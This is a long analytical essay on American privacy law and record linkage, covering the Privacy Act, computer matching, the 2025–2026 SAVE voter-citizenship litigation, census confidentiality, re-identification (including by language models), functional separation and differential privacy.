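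The Nordic countries show that a universal identifier need not take away people's freedom. Denmark has given every resident a number since 1968, and its agencies use it to deliver services and do medical research that would be harder in the United States. But the committee argued that safeguards should come before the identifier, and in 1973 the United States already used Social Security numbers without adequate safeguards.

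Congress enacted very little of what the committee proposed. The Privacy Act forbids federal, state and local agencies to deny people a legal right or benefit because they refuse to give their Social Security number. An agency that asks for the number must say whether people have to give it, what law allows the request, and how it will use the number. The ban on denying benefits does not apply when a federal statute requires the number, or when an agency's rules required it for a system that was running before 1975. Those exceptions covered most of the large federal uses. In 1976 Congress also let states demand the number for taxes, welfare, driver's licenses and vehicle registration. The Act put no limit on private companies, and it did not stop an agency that already had the number from using it to link files.

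### Linking files without a center

FEDNET, the shared computer network that Ford opposed in 1974, tested the separation of files even before the Act passed. The General Services Administration wanted the network to save money and did not propose merging any records. Critics of the network objected that one department could reach another's files once someone decided it should, and the agency soon dropped the plan. This was a narrow success for the safeguard, because within a few years agencies could get much the same result by mailing each other tapes.

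In 1977, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared state welfare rolls with the federal payroll by Social Security number in an effort called Project Match. Its secretary, Joseph Califano, wanted to find federal employees who were drawing welfare they were not entitled to. Four years earlier, the department's own advisers had urged restraint in linking records. The Civil Service Commission, which held the payroll records, at first resisted. Its general counsel pointed out that the commission had not collected information on employees to detect welfare abuse. The agencies got around this objection by publishing a routine use.

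The computers produced roughly 33,000 raw matches. Many of the people matched were doing nothing wrong, since a parent with a low-paid government job could qualify for welfare. More than a year of investigation led to a few dozen convictions, all for minor offenses. That is a small return, but this doesn't count people who may have stopped claiming because they expected to be caught. Officials thought the method was promising. The number of federal matches about tripled between 1980 and 1984.

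Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. The law regulates computer comparisons that agencies use to decide who qualifies for federal benefits, to recover money owed under those programs, or to check federal payrolls. Before sharing records, the agencies must sign an agreement that states the match's purpose, legal authority and expected savings. A board of senior officials in each agency must approve the agreement, which expires after 18 months unless renewed. The law also requires an agency to verify a match before cutting off someone's benefit. It exempts matches for statistics and many matches for tax and criminal investigations.

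These rules made matching more orderly but not much less common. The boards consist of the agencies' own officials, who have little reason to refuse a colleague. GAO concluded in 1993 that the law had done little to improve decisions about which matches to run.

The 1988 law also says that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a "national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals" from other agencies' systems, or the direct linking of those systems. Although this resembles a ban, it only prevents an agency from citing the 1988 law as its permission. It doesn't stop an agency that has permission under another law, and this limit became important in 2026.

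Congress did stop one project. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department's research agency began Total Information Awareness, a program to search many databases for patterns of purchases, travel and communication that might reveal a terrorist plot. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, ran it. His researchers were developing software to query separate databases, so they did not need to combine the records in one file. They were also working on ways to hide people's identities until an analyst had grounds to see them, but few outsiders trusted such promises, partly because of the program's name. Senator Wyden led the opposition, and in September 2003 Congress cut off the program's funding. It allowed some of the tools to be used against foreign targets, and intelligence agencies took over parts of the research. Congress could end a program by cutting its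 funding, but it had much less control over techniques that other agencies could adopt.

By then officials and commentators had begun to describe separate files as a fault. In March 2025 President Trump signed an order on "eliminating information silos." It told agency heads to open all unclassified records to officials chosen by them or the president, to withdraw within 30 days any guidance that hindered sharing, and to review their system notices for obstacles. It also claimed "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money, including data held by contractors. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one applied only as far as the law allowed. But officials who refused to share records now had to explain why, rather than those who wanted to share them.

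### How SAVE came to cover citizens

Five days later Trump signed an order on elections. It told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give states a free way to check registered voters' citizenship, and the Social Security Administration to open its records for that purpose. DHS already ran the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) program, which Congress had set up in 1986 so that benefit offices could check an immigrant's status. A clerk entered one person's immigration number, and SAVE searched mainly immigration records. States had used it to check voters since 2005, but it generally could not check people born in the United States, because most of them have no immigration number.

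DHS and Social Security signed an agreement on May 15, 2025, and a week later DHS launched a version of SAVE that was nearly a different system. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, lists three main changes. SAVE could now search Social Security's master file, which includes citizens by birth. It accepted a Social Security number, or just the last four digits, in place of an immigration number. States could upload their whole voter lists at once.

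Suppose Ana Ruiz got her Social Security number as a foreign student and became a citizen ten years later. Her state uploads her name, birth date and last four digits. DHS passes them to Social Security, which finds her record and sends back her full number, her place of birth and a citizenship code that still lists her as a foreigner. If the record also contains her immigration number, SAVE searches other federal systems, and an analyst may review the case by hand. One of these steps will probably reveal her naturalization. Without that number, the automatic search ends, and SAVE prompts the state either to supply the number, which it probably doesn't have, or to ask Ruiz for proof of citizenship.

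Her record is out of date through no fault of hers, because nobody has to tell Social Security about a change of citizenship until they ask for a new card or claim a benefit. The agency described its citizenship data as accurate for its own programs, but warned that "if used later for other purposes, it may not be current." A universal identifier can match Ana Ruiz to her own record every time, but it cannot correct an outdated entry in that record.

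DHS launched the new version without the advance notice that the Privacy Act requires. It did not publish a notice until October 31, more than five months later, and Social Security published its own on November 12. The DHS notice invited comments until December 1, the same day the new routine uses were to take effect. By then, DHS reviewers had recorded in July and again in September that the changed system was "not in compliance" with the Act. They had also noted that shortcomings in Social Security's data could produce false results.

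The best argument for the new SAVE is the number of checks it handled. Solicitor General D. John Sauer (2026), in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, told the Supreme Court that the system had confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as possible noncitizens. That is about one flag for every 2,300 voters confirmed, and the confirmed voters never had to look for a birth certificate. Before the overhaul, five states had sued the federal government because they could not get answers to most of their questions from the old SAVE. Federal agencies had also sent the system more than 298 million requests to check who qualified for benefits, mostly using Social Security numbers and bulk uploads.

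Sauer also argued that SAVE never labels anyone a noncitizen. It reports only that it could not confirm citizenship, and the state decides what to do. That is true of the software, but people on the list could still lose their registrations. Texas gave them 30 days to prove their citizenship and announced that it would refer to its attorney general any noncitizens who had voted. Of four naturalized citizens who described their experiences in the lawsuit, two sent their papers in time, and Texas canceled the registrations of the other two.

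Four people are too few to establish an error rate. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5* (2026) described a better figure in December 2026, from an examination of the program that found 22 percent of the people flagged were citizens. If that share held for everyone Sauer counted, about 6,300 would be citizens. SAVE would then be far more accurate than the hypothetical check described earlier, in which most of the flags were false. But not all of the remaining 78 percent are proven noncitizens, because when a person never answers the state's letter, their citizenship remains unconfirmed.

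The government's totals also included people who had not been able to vote. In July 2026 DHS announced that it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. The secretary of state's office replied that most of them had applied to register but had never been on the rolls (Groves, 2026, *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*). Georgia's ordinary procedure had apparently kept them off.

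### SAVE in three courts

The League of Women Voters and the privacy group EPIC sued in September 2025. Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend the system that November because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. After states ran their voter rolls through SAVE and canceled citizens' registrations, the plaintiffs had evidence of that harm.

On June 22, 2026, she ruled for them and struck down the new system and the two notices. She quoted Carl Kaysen, who told a Senate subcommittee in 1967 that a data center would have to identify people somehow, probably by Social Security number. She wrote that Congress had passed the Privacy Act to prevent "precisely this type of centralized data bank."

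Sooknanan relied on more than the history. She found that the Social Security Administration had collected its records to run benefits and establish who could work, and that checking voters had no real connection to either purpose. Disclosing the records to DHS and the states was therefore not a compatible routine use under the Privacy Act. The government argued that it had issued Social Security numbers, not collected them. Sooknanan answered that a number becomes part of a record when the agency attaches it to a name and a birth date. She also held that the late notices violated the Privacy Act and that the system violated a separate confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act. She did not decide whether the agencies had broken the 1988 matching law.

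The government's most important argument relied on a 1996 immigration law, which Congress passed partly because some cities had told their employees not to report people to the immigration service. One section bars any government entity or official from restricting the exchange of information about anyone's citizenship or immigration status with the immigration authorities, "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law." Another requires those authorities to answer when a state asks about someone's status. The government argued that together these sections permitted the new SAVE.

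Sooknanan disagreed. She reasoned that a rule barring officials from blocking an exchange does not authorize exchanges that other laws forbid. Justice Department lawyers had taken a similar view in 1999, when they considered whether the same section overrode census confidentiality. She also pointed out that the 1996 law had created a small pilot program in which Social Security could confirm the numbers of newly hired workers. Congress limited the pilot to four years and banned any other use of its data. It would have had little reason to set those limits if another section of the same law had already opened all of Social Security's citizenship records.

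DHS switched off the new functions and appealed. In July a federal court in Florida ordered it to switch them back on for four states that had settled an earlier lawsuit, so for a while DHS ran both versions. On September 4, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one not to suspend Sooknanan's order during the appeal, mainly because the government had raised its central defense under the Social Security Act only after losing, and the majority would not excuse the delay. The government argued that the confidentiality rule protects only records obtained or kept under laws passed since October 1990, whereas Social Security numbers date from the 1930s. The majority also doubted this argument, but the dissenting judge, Gregory Katsas, found it persuasive.

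The Supreme Court granted the suspension three weeks later by a vote of 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. In its unsigned opinion in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority accepted that at least one plaintiff probably had the right to sue, since having to prove one's citizenship again is an injury. But it held that the government will probably win because of the 1996 law. The majority reasoned that if nobody may restrict the sending of citizenship information to DHS, Congress must have meant to let DHS request and receive it. Otherwise officials would break the Privacy Act by sending the information and the 1996 law by withholding it.

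Justice Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the 1996 law restrains people and agencies. When a statute such as the Privacy Act bars a disclosure, the restriction comes from the statute itself, and the 1996 law does not mention statutes. The majority called this distinction illusory because a law takes effect only when an official invokes it. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) also quotes her criticism of the majority's "omission of any consideration of the harms" that might follow for recently naturalized citizens, who might lose their voter registrations or have to prove their status before voting.

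Sooknanan's interpretation seems better, though the question is close enough that reasonable judges could differ. The majority's one strong point is that "Notwithstanding any other provision" is about the plainest phrase Congress has for overriding other laws. But the phrase overrides them only for what the rest of the sentence covers, and that sentence is about people who obstruct an exchange. The facts hardest to reconcile with the majority's reading are the hiring pilot and the 29 years in which no administration used the 1996 law to connect SAVE to Social Security.

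The Supreme Court's order lasts only while the appeal continues. The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear the case quickly but had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the government can use SAVE to check voter rolls and, NPR reports, to compile lists of the adult citizens in each state. Such lists come close to the population register the 1973 committee feared. The effect on the November midterms was uncertain because federal law generally bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election.

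If the majority's view prevails, it will not allow every kind of databank, because the 1996 law covers information about citizenship and immigration status and gives no general permission to pool health records or tax returns. But the majority's reasoning shows how little protection the 1988 clause offers. Congress declined to authorize a national databank in 1988, and the government found its authority in a law passed eight years later for a different purpose. A clause that prohibited linking the Social Security file to other systems unless a later law expressly named that file would be harder to get around. A future Congress could still repeal it, but courts would be less likely to find that Congress had done so by accident.

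### Identifying people without a number

Even if Congress barred every agency except the Social Security Administration from using Social Security numbers, those agencies could still link most of their files, because ordinary facts identify people when combined.

The amount of information needed is surprisingly small. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that divides the possibilities in half. Singling out one person among 340 million takes about 28.3 bits, because 2 to the power of 28.3 is about 340 million. Three facts that appear on countless forms can supply more than that:

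| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
| Date of birth, over 80 years | 29,200 | 14.8 |
| Five-digit postal code | about 33,000 | 15.0 |
| All three together | about 1.9 billion | 30.8 |

There are more than five times as many combinations as Americans. If people were spread evenly, most would have a combination to themselves. In an average postal code of about 10,300 people, a resident would have an 84 percent chance of being the only person with their sex and date of birth. But many Americans live in much larger postal codes, and in one with 60,000 people the chance falls to about 36 percent. The three facts therefore provide fewer useful bits than the table suggests.

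Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, calculated from the 1990 census that birth date, sex and postal code could single out 87 percent of Americans. Philippe Golle, using the 2000 census and a different method, put the figure at 63 percent. In the 1990s, after Massachusetts released hospital records of state employees without their names, Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and used it to find the record of the governor, William Weld. Only six people in Cambridge had his birth date. Three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his postal code.

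Real files are messier, with misspelled names and old addresses. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, of Canada's national statistics office, published a method for linking them that agencies still use in various forms. For each field, the method compares how often two records agree when they belong to the same person with how often they agree by chance. Suppose clerks get surnames right 95 percent of the time. About 0.8 percent of Americans are called Smith, so a match on Smith scores log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.008), or about 7 bits. A match on a surname shared by only one person in 100,000 scores more than 16. A program adds the scores for all the fields, subtracts points for disagreements, and links the records if the total is high enough. If both files had included a birth date, such a program could probably have told apart the two John Smiths who troubled Congress in 1966.

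This method needs data in columns. Letters, interviews and online posts contain just as many clues, but until recently a person had to read them to find those clues. Suppose the benefits office removes Ruiz's name from her complaint letter, which mentions that she is a nurse in a town of 20,000 and has an illness that affects one person in a thousand. The town supplies 14 bits. About one American in a hundred is a nurse, which leaves some 200 people, and the illness will probably leave only her. This estimate is rough because the clues may not be independent, since a town with a hospital has more nurses. A language model can pick out such details from thousands of letters in an afternoon.

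In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Rui Xin and colleagues tested whether removing names and other obvious identifiers protects people. They ran medical case descriptions through a commercial Microsoft tool that deletes such details, then tried to link the cleaned text to a person using a few harmless facts they already knew about that person. By their measure, the tool left 74 percent of the information in one dataset exposed. The cases came from medical exam questions, and real patients' notes may be easier or harder to link.

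In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, without the participants' names. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, examined 24 of the interviews with scientists and found that widely available models with web search could connect six of them to particular published works, which in some cases identified the speaker. Scientists are easier to identify this way than truck drivers or waiters, because their interviews describe research that they also publish under their own names.

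The largest test so far is *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Simon Lermen and colleagues. The researchers tested whether a language model could match profiles they already knew belonged to the same person. Some pairs combined an account on the technology forum Hacker News with a profile on the professional network LinkedIn, and others came from splitting a Reddit user's posts in two. In the best case, the model matched 68 percent of the pairs when nine out of ten of its matches had to be correct, while the best older method matched almost none. The researchers could check the Hacker News matches because these users had publicly mentioned their LinkedIn profiles, so the users were probably less careful than people who want to hide. The result still suggests that many people who write under an assumed name rely on the effort it takes to identify them, which is now much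 smaller.

An investigator looking for leads can accept one wrong match in ten, but that is far too many for an agency that stops a benefit or cancels a registration because of a match. The share of wrong matches may also rise when the search covers a whole country instead of a prepared list, because more people happen to fit. An agency that used such a tool would need to verify each match independently, as the 1988 law requires for federal benefits.

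The 1988 law might not apply, however. It covers comparisons between systems of records, or between a system of records and certain outside files. A folder of letters that staff don't retrieve by name may not be a system of records. If the benefits office used a model to compare that folder with a folder of anonymous tips and identify which letters and tips came from the same person, it could link them without a shared number, and perhaps without running what the law defines as a matching program. Congress could close this gap by defining a match as any process that joins information about the same person from different files, whether it uses a number, a birth date or a model's guess.

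Keeping government databases from sharing a common identifier is still worthwhile, though it is no longer enough. SAVE went from one query at a time to more than a million a day after DHS let states use Social Security numbers and upload lists. Austria gets much of the benefit of a national number without giving every office the same one. Each resident has a secret base number, from which a one-way calculation produces a different number for each area of government, such as taxes or health. A tax official can use the tax number to find a taxpayer reliably, but not to look up that person's medical file. When the law allows two offices to link their records, a separate authority makes the connection.

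That arrangement works best when the offices hold few other details in common, since a shared birth date and postal code would undo much of its protection. It also depends on who can open both files. A model with access only to the complaint letters can guess who wrote one, but it cannot add that person's tax return. An agency that gives the same model access to both files removes the last practical barrier between them, even if the files use different numbers.

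## Keeping research apart from decisions about individuals

The economists who proposed the National Data Center wanted to join files about the same person, but they had no interest in making decisions about that person. Under a rule called functional separation, they could join the files, but an organization holding data for research or statistics could not use it to make decisions about the individuals in it. Information could move from a case file into a study, but not from the study back into a case file.

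Suppose researchers ask Ana Ruiz how she manages on her benefit, and she tells them that she sometimes minds a neighbor's children for cash. They keep her name because they want to interview her again next year and compare her answers with her wage records. Functional separation would bar her caseworker from ever seeing those answers. Anonymization would instead remove or blur details until nobody could tell whose answers they were. That protection fails once someone works out the names, which language models have made easier. Functional separation can protect her even though the researchers know her name, but only if officials obey the rule and legislators leave it in place.

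### The second code of 1973

The Privacy Protection Study Commission popularized the term in 1977, but the advisory committee of 1973 had already worked out most of the idea. Its members had expected to leave research files alone because they assumed that most contained no names and that statutes protected the rest. Their report for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare describes how they learned that these assumptions were wrong. Federal programs increasingly had to show results, so evaluators kept names in order to compare the same people before and after a program. Few laws protected those names from subpoena.

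In 1969 a New Jersey county prosecutor subpoenaed the payment histories of 14 families in a federally funded experiment that supplemented poor households' incomes. He suspected them of hiding the money from the welfare office. The research contract promised to keep such information "strictly confidential," but the researchers found that they had no legal basis for refusing the subpoena. The investigation ended when their firm agreed to repay any welfare the families should not have received. Two years later a grand jury spent four months examining the experiment, and a Senate committee and Congress's auditors also sought the files.

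The committee therefore wrote a separate code for systems used only for statistics and research. The code left out the right to see one's own record, because people have little reason to inspect a record that cannot affect them. That reasoning holds only if the record cannot in fact affect them, so the committee asked Congress to protect identifiable research data from subpoenas and other legal demands. The protection would cover both private and public researchers. Either the researcher or the person in the file could invoke it, but only the person in the file could waive it.

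The code also required organizations to make their data available for independent analysis. Keeping data about individuals secret can also hide errors in research. The committee had heard of a state agency that compared welfare recipients' declared earnings with their employers' reports and concluded that many were committing "apparent fraud." The comparison could not support that conclusion, but outsiders were unlikely to discover the error because the agency had not released usable data.

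Congress adopted only part of this. The Privacy Act lets agencies release records for statistical research in a form that does not identify anyone, but it gives researchers no general immunity from subpoenas. Congress had already allowed such immunity for drug abuse studies and later extended it to other health research.

### Census answers

The committee used the census as its model. It wrote that in 1942 the War Department asked for the names and addresses of Japanese Americans on the West Coast, and that the Census Bureau refused because the law forbade disclosure. But Congress suspended that law in March 1942.

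Census confidentiality began as a promise to businesses, which feared regulators and competitors. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace it to a 1909 law that protected business returns. Individuals had only President William Howard Taft's proclamation that nobody could be "harmed in any way by furnishing the information required." During the First World War, officials argued that the proclamation was not law and used answers from the 1910 census to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. Congress extended the legal protection to individuals in 1929.

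Ten years later the FBI proposed opening census answers to intelligence agencies. The Census Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, fought the plan, and President Roosevelt shelved it. In 1941, after Roosevelt won reelection, his administration forced Austin to retire. Austin's successor, J.C. Capt, revived the idea within days of his confirmation. In March 1942 it became a section of the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Department give any census record to any agency that wanted it for the conduct of the war.

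In August 1943 the Treasury, which ran the Secret Service, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Census Bureau supplied them within seven days, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. The list covered 79 people, HeraldNet reports. The 1942 act made the disclosure legal, Fordham University notes. The bureau denied for decades that it had released names. It had kept no proof of the disclosure, but Anderson and Seltzer found proof in the Commerce Department's files. They have found no record of a similar list for the West Coast.

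There, the bureau gave officials block-by-block figures on where Japanese Americans lived. These probably did far more harm than the list of 79 names, because the government was removing whole communities. Yet functional separation, strictly defined, does not forbid publishing a table about a group, even if someone then uses it against everyone in the group.

The wartime section lapsed in 1947. Under the present law, the bureau may not use a person's answers for "any purpose other than the statistical purposes" for which she gave them, and no official can make an exception. Employees swear a lifelong oath, and one who breaks it faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In 1961, the Supreme Court let antitrust investigators demand a paper company's own copies of its census forms, and Congress protected such copies the next year. In 1980, FBI agents arrived at a Colorado Springs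 census office with a search warrant, and an employee held them off until her superiors settled the matter without giving up any confidential answers.

The bureau is not known to have handed over people's census answers for use against them since 1943, but the 1943 case took 64 years to come to light. The safeguard seems to have lasted because it has no exception for "compatible" purposes that officials could interpret broadly, and because the bureau needs people to trust it enough to answer. It failed earlier, when the administration replaced a director who objected and Congress changed the law.

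In 2002 Congress gave similar protection to information that other federal agencies collect for exclusively statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act bars agencies from using such data in identifiable form for enforcement, benefit decisions or anything else affecting a respondent's rights, unless the respondent consents. Violations carry the same maximum penalties. The act covers ordinary case files, including those researchers borrow, only if the agency acquires the data under such a pledge.

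The administration's plans for 2030 put new pressure on the census. It has proposed leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the headcount, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that a citizenship question is also among the changes under review. The watchdog group CREW has objected to collecting data on legal status. To exclude these noncitizens, the bureau would have to establish their status and keep it with their addresses, at least for a time. Functional separation permits such a file as long as nobody uses it for enforcement, but immigration officers would find it extremely useful.

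The Supreme Court's September 2026 order on SAVE makes this more worrying. If the majority's reading of the 1996 immigration law survives the appeal, a future administration could argue that the law overrides census confidentiality too, even though the Justice Department concluded otherwise in 1999. A court might well reject the argument, since the census law is more specific and carries criminal penalties. Congress could settle the question by explicitly exempting census answers from the 1996 law before the bureau asks about citizenship in 2030.

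### What researchers lost, and what they got back

Nobody can list the studies that economists would have done with a National Data Center, so the loss to research from not building one is hard to measure. The immediate loss was probably modest, because anyone trying to match files in the 1960s could have matched only a few. The longer delay did more harm because it left researchers relying on follow-up surveys, which are expensive and lose participants, who often forget what they earned.

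The Moving to Opportunity housing experiment shows what linked records can add. Starting in 1994, the government used a lottery to offer some families in public housing vouchers to move to less poor neighborhoods. Later surveys found little effect on earnings. In 2015 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz linked the children to tax records and found that those who had moved before age 13 earned about 31 percent more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families had not been offered vouchers. Some of the delay in finding this was unavoidable because the children had to grow up, but without the tax records the government might have gone on believing that the moves had not raised anyone's income.

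The fight also damaged the census politically. Kraus counts 44 bills in 1967 and 1968, and 70 more in the next two years, that would have limited the questions people had to answer. None became law. Later administrations considered merging statistical agencies, without much result.

Meanwhile, the Census Bureau quietly did some of the center's work. It released a one-in-a-thousand sample of 1960 census records, without the geographic detail that would have made people easy to identify. It also matched census records with tax and Social Security files to check their accuracy. For its 1982 economic and agriculture censuses, it took data on small businesses from administrative records instead of mailing four million questionnaires, which saved nearly $70 million and spared the owners the paperwork.

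Outside researchers gained secure access to the bureau's files in 1994, when it opened its first research data center in Boston. There are now more than 30. A researcher proposes a project, passes a background check, takes the bureau's lifelong oath and works on files from which staff have removed names and Social Security numbers. Staff also check results before releasing them from the secure system. This arrangement is close to what Ruggles wanted in 1965, but it specifies the controls that his committee left vague. Its main fault is that approval can take many months, which is hard on students and on researchers at universities with no site nearby.

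The planned National Secure Data Service would take this further. A federal commission on evidence in policymaking recommended it in 2017, and in 2022 Congress authorized a demonstration project at the National Science Foundation. The commission wanted the service to link files temporarily for approved projects, without building a permanent warehouse. That answers part of Gallagher's objection, since a link that staff destroy after each study cannot grow into a dossier. But the service could still link the files again, so it would need a legal ban on other uses as firm as the one in the census law.

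Gallagher was right to stop a center whose sponsors could not explain its limits, but researchers should not have had to wait almost three decades for a secure alternative.

### Is training a statistical use?

A developer could try to bring AI training under the same tolerant rules. European law generally treats reuse for statistics as compatible with the purpose for which an organization collected the data, provided there are safeguards. The American law of 2002 counts developing methods that support statistical work as a statistical purpose. The argument for training runs as follows:

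1. A statistical use produces knowledge about groups without identifying the people in them.
2. Training fits a model's weights to patterns across a huge number of texts, and one person's words barely affect them.
3. The finished model therefore contains general patterns and nobody's record.
4. Nobody uses the training data to decide anything about the people it describes.

If all this is true, training is as harmless to Ruiz as a table of average benefits. The definition in the first premise is sound, and the account of training is roughly right for most text. An economist who estimates how schooling affects income also starts with individual records and ends with numbers that describe a pattern.

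But the model may still contain records. The economist may reduce a million people to ten numbers, too few to hold anyone's biography. A large language model has billions of weights, and the memorization experiments show that it can reproduce some people's details exactly. Even if one letter changes the weights only slightly, that may be enough to make a phone number in it recoverable.

The claim about decisions may be true when training ends but stop being true a month later. The benefits office could train a model on old case files to study why claims go wrong, then use it to score new claims for fraud, including Ruiz's. European law's recital on statistics requires the result to be aggregate data and rules out using it to support decisions about any particular person.

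A developer could fairly argue that a model that retains nothing of Ruiz's file does not break the strict rule, because scoring her by a general pattern does not use her record against her. Insurers also apply general statistics to individuals when they price policies with tables of death rates, and this is not generally considered a misuse of death certificates. But people answer researchers' questions because they expect no trouble from doing so, and the 14 families in New Jersey would probably not have joined a study that trained a welfare fraud detector. An office that trains a model to score applicants also has an administrative purpose from the start, even if it calls the training research.

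The argument works for some models. Since 2014 the Bureau of Labor Statistics has used software trained on past reports to sort written descriptions of workplace injuries into categories for its published tables. The bureau controls the model and uses its output to produce statistics. An agency that claims a statistical purpose for training should accept the same limits on the finished model. It should test whether anyone can extract records from the model, keep the model under the law that protects the underlying data, and never use it to decide an individual case.

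### Differential privacy

Statisticians have a mathematical way to limit what a result reveals about any one person. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other does not. A randomized calculation M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

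Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much one person can affect the odds of any result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose 12 people, including Ruiz, mention depression in their letters to the benefits office. Before publishing the count, the office adds a random whole number to it. This number has a 1/3 chance of being 0, a 1/6 chance of being 1, and a 1/6 chance of being -1. The chance halves with each further step away from zero.

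| Published count | Chance if Ruiz's letter is included (true count 12) | Chance if it is not (true count 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 11 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 12 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 13 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Including Ruiz's letter changes the probability of any published number by at most a factor of two, so e^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. A neighbor who knew about the other 11 letters and thought there was a 50 percent chance that Ruiz had written one like them could become at most two-thirds sure. The published count falls within two of the true count five times out of six. An error of two is serious in a count of 12 but trivial in a count of 12,000. The protection also weakens with each release. If the office published ten such counts that included her, with fresh noise each time, the factor could reach 2^10, or 1,024.

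The Census Bureau used this method for the 2020 census after its own tests showed that outsiders could rebuild many individual records from the tables it had published in 2010. Some demographers and local officials objected that the noise distorted figures for small places. On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" from the bureau's statistics. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that the order took effect without public comment. Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* shows from the order's text that it tells the bureau to publish broader categories instead, and to withhold figures only as a last resort.

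The Commerce Department wants accurate figures, and noise makes them less accurate. But Johnson and Bowen warn in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Census Bureau back toward the methods of 1980, which the bureau's simulated attacks had shown to be inadequate. By August the order had indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026).

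Accounts of the likely losses conflict. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that bureau leaders told an August conference they were not discontinuing any data products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, relying on notes from people at the same session, reports that officials confirmed they would pull entire datasets. Both reports may be accurate if a survey can continue while some of its tables disappear. Small communities stand to lose either way, because noise distorts their figures most and broad categories can hide them altogether.

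To train a language model with differential privacy, a developer calculates how each training passage would change the weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the combined change, so that no single passage has much influence. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it had trained this way from the start. Its ε was at most 2, which means that adding or removing one passage could change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most about 7.4, plus a tiny allowance for failure. Google detected no memorization in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

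Google applied the guarantee to each passage of 1,024 tokens, so the model may still learn someone's phone number if it appears on hundreds of pages. A benefits office could protect people better by applying the guarantee to all of a person's letters together, though it would probably need to add more noise.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy less when it is used to fine-tune an existing model, because the model has already learned the language from other text. In 2021 Da Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to judge whether one sentence followed from another. It was right 87.8 percent of the time with differential privacy and 90.2 percent without. That loss would be acceptable in a model that sends letters to the right desk. Their ε was 6.7, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 800. Known attacks usually achieve much less than the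 mathematics allows, so the noise may still help in practice, but an office should not call that a strong guarantee.

Even with a small ε, differential privacy limits only what a model learns from the inclusion of a person's data in the training set. If other people's letters show that those who mention a certain drug usually have depression, the model can predict that Ruiz has depression without having trained on her letter. The office can still use that prediction to deny her claim. The original letters also remain in its files, where a careless employee can leak them or a prosecutor can demand them. Adding noise to the 1942 block figures would not have protected Japanese Americans either, because a count of 40 people on a block, give or take two, would still have shown the Army where to go.

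## The line between government and private data

With few exceptions, the safeguards described so far bind only federal agencies. Functional separation can keep Ana Ruiz's caseworker from reading what she told researchers about minding children for cash. But no general federal law stops a company from guessing the same thing from her phone's movements and her online posts, then selling the guess to the benefits office. The Senate's first privacy bill of 1974 would have covered that company.

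### Why the Act left companies out

The bill's sponsors wrote it to cover every government body and private organization that kept a personal information system. A federal board would have supervised them all and could have ordered violators to stop. The sponsors were following the 1973 advisory committee, which had wanted one code for public and private databanks.

The American Civil Liberties Union's representative told the senators that the five biggest retail credit companies had files on 54 million people, and that a medical bureau in Connecticut supplied life insurers with information on 13 million. Banks let investigators look through customers' canceled checks without a subpoena and without telling the customers. The law professor Arthur Miller had warned Congress in 1971 that corporations seemed to be exchanging files with one another and with law enforcement.

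The Senate Committee on Government Operations removed private companies from the bill mainly because it lacked the time and staff to investigate them. Elliot Richardson, who had commissioned the 1973 report, thought the hearing record too thin to support a law for private industry. Businesses objected to the cost, which they expected to pass on to consumers. Alan Westin, a leading privacy scholar, wanted people to be able to see and challenge most private-sector files, but he too opposed covering those files in the bill because he thought it impractical and dangerous "to regulate and register many tens or hundreds of thousands of files."

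Westin was right about registration, because a board that had to keep track of every dentist's appointment book would have had little time for other work. But a company can let people see and correct their files without registering with anyone, as credit bureaus had done since the 1970 law. The senators could have kept those duties and dropped the register. Westin also warned that large systems would be "extremely costly" to change once built, and companies spent the next decades building such systems.

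### One industry at a time

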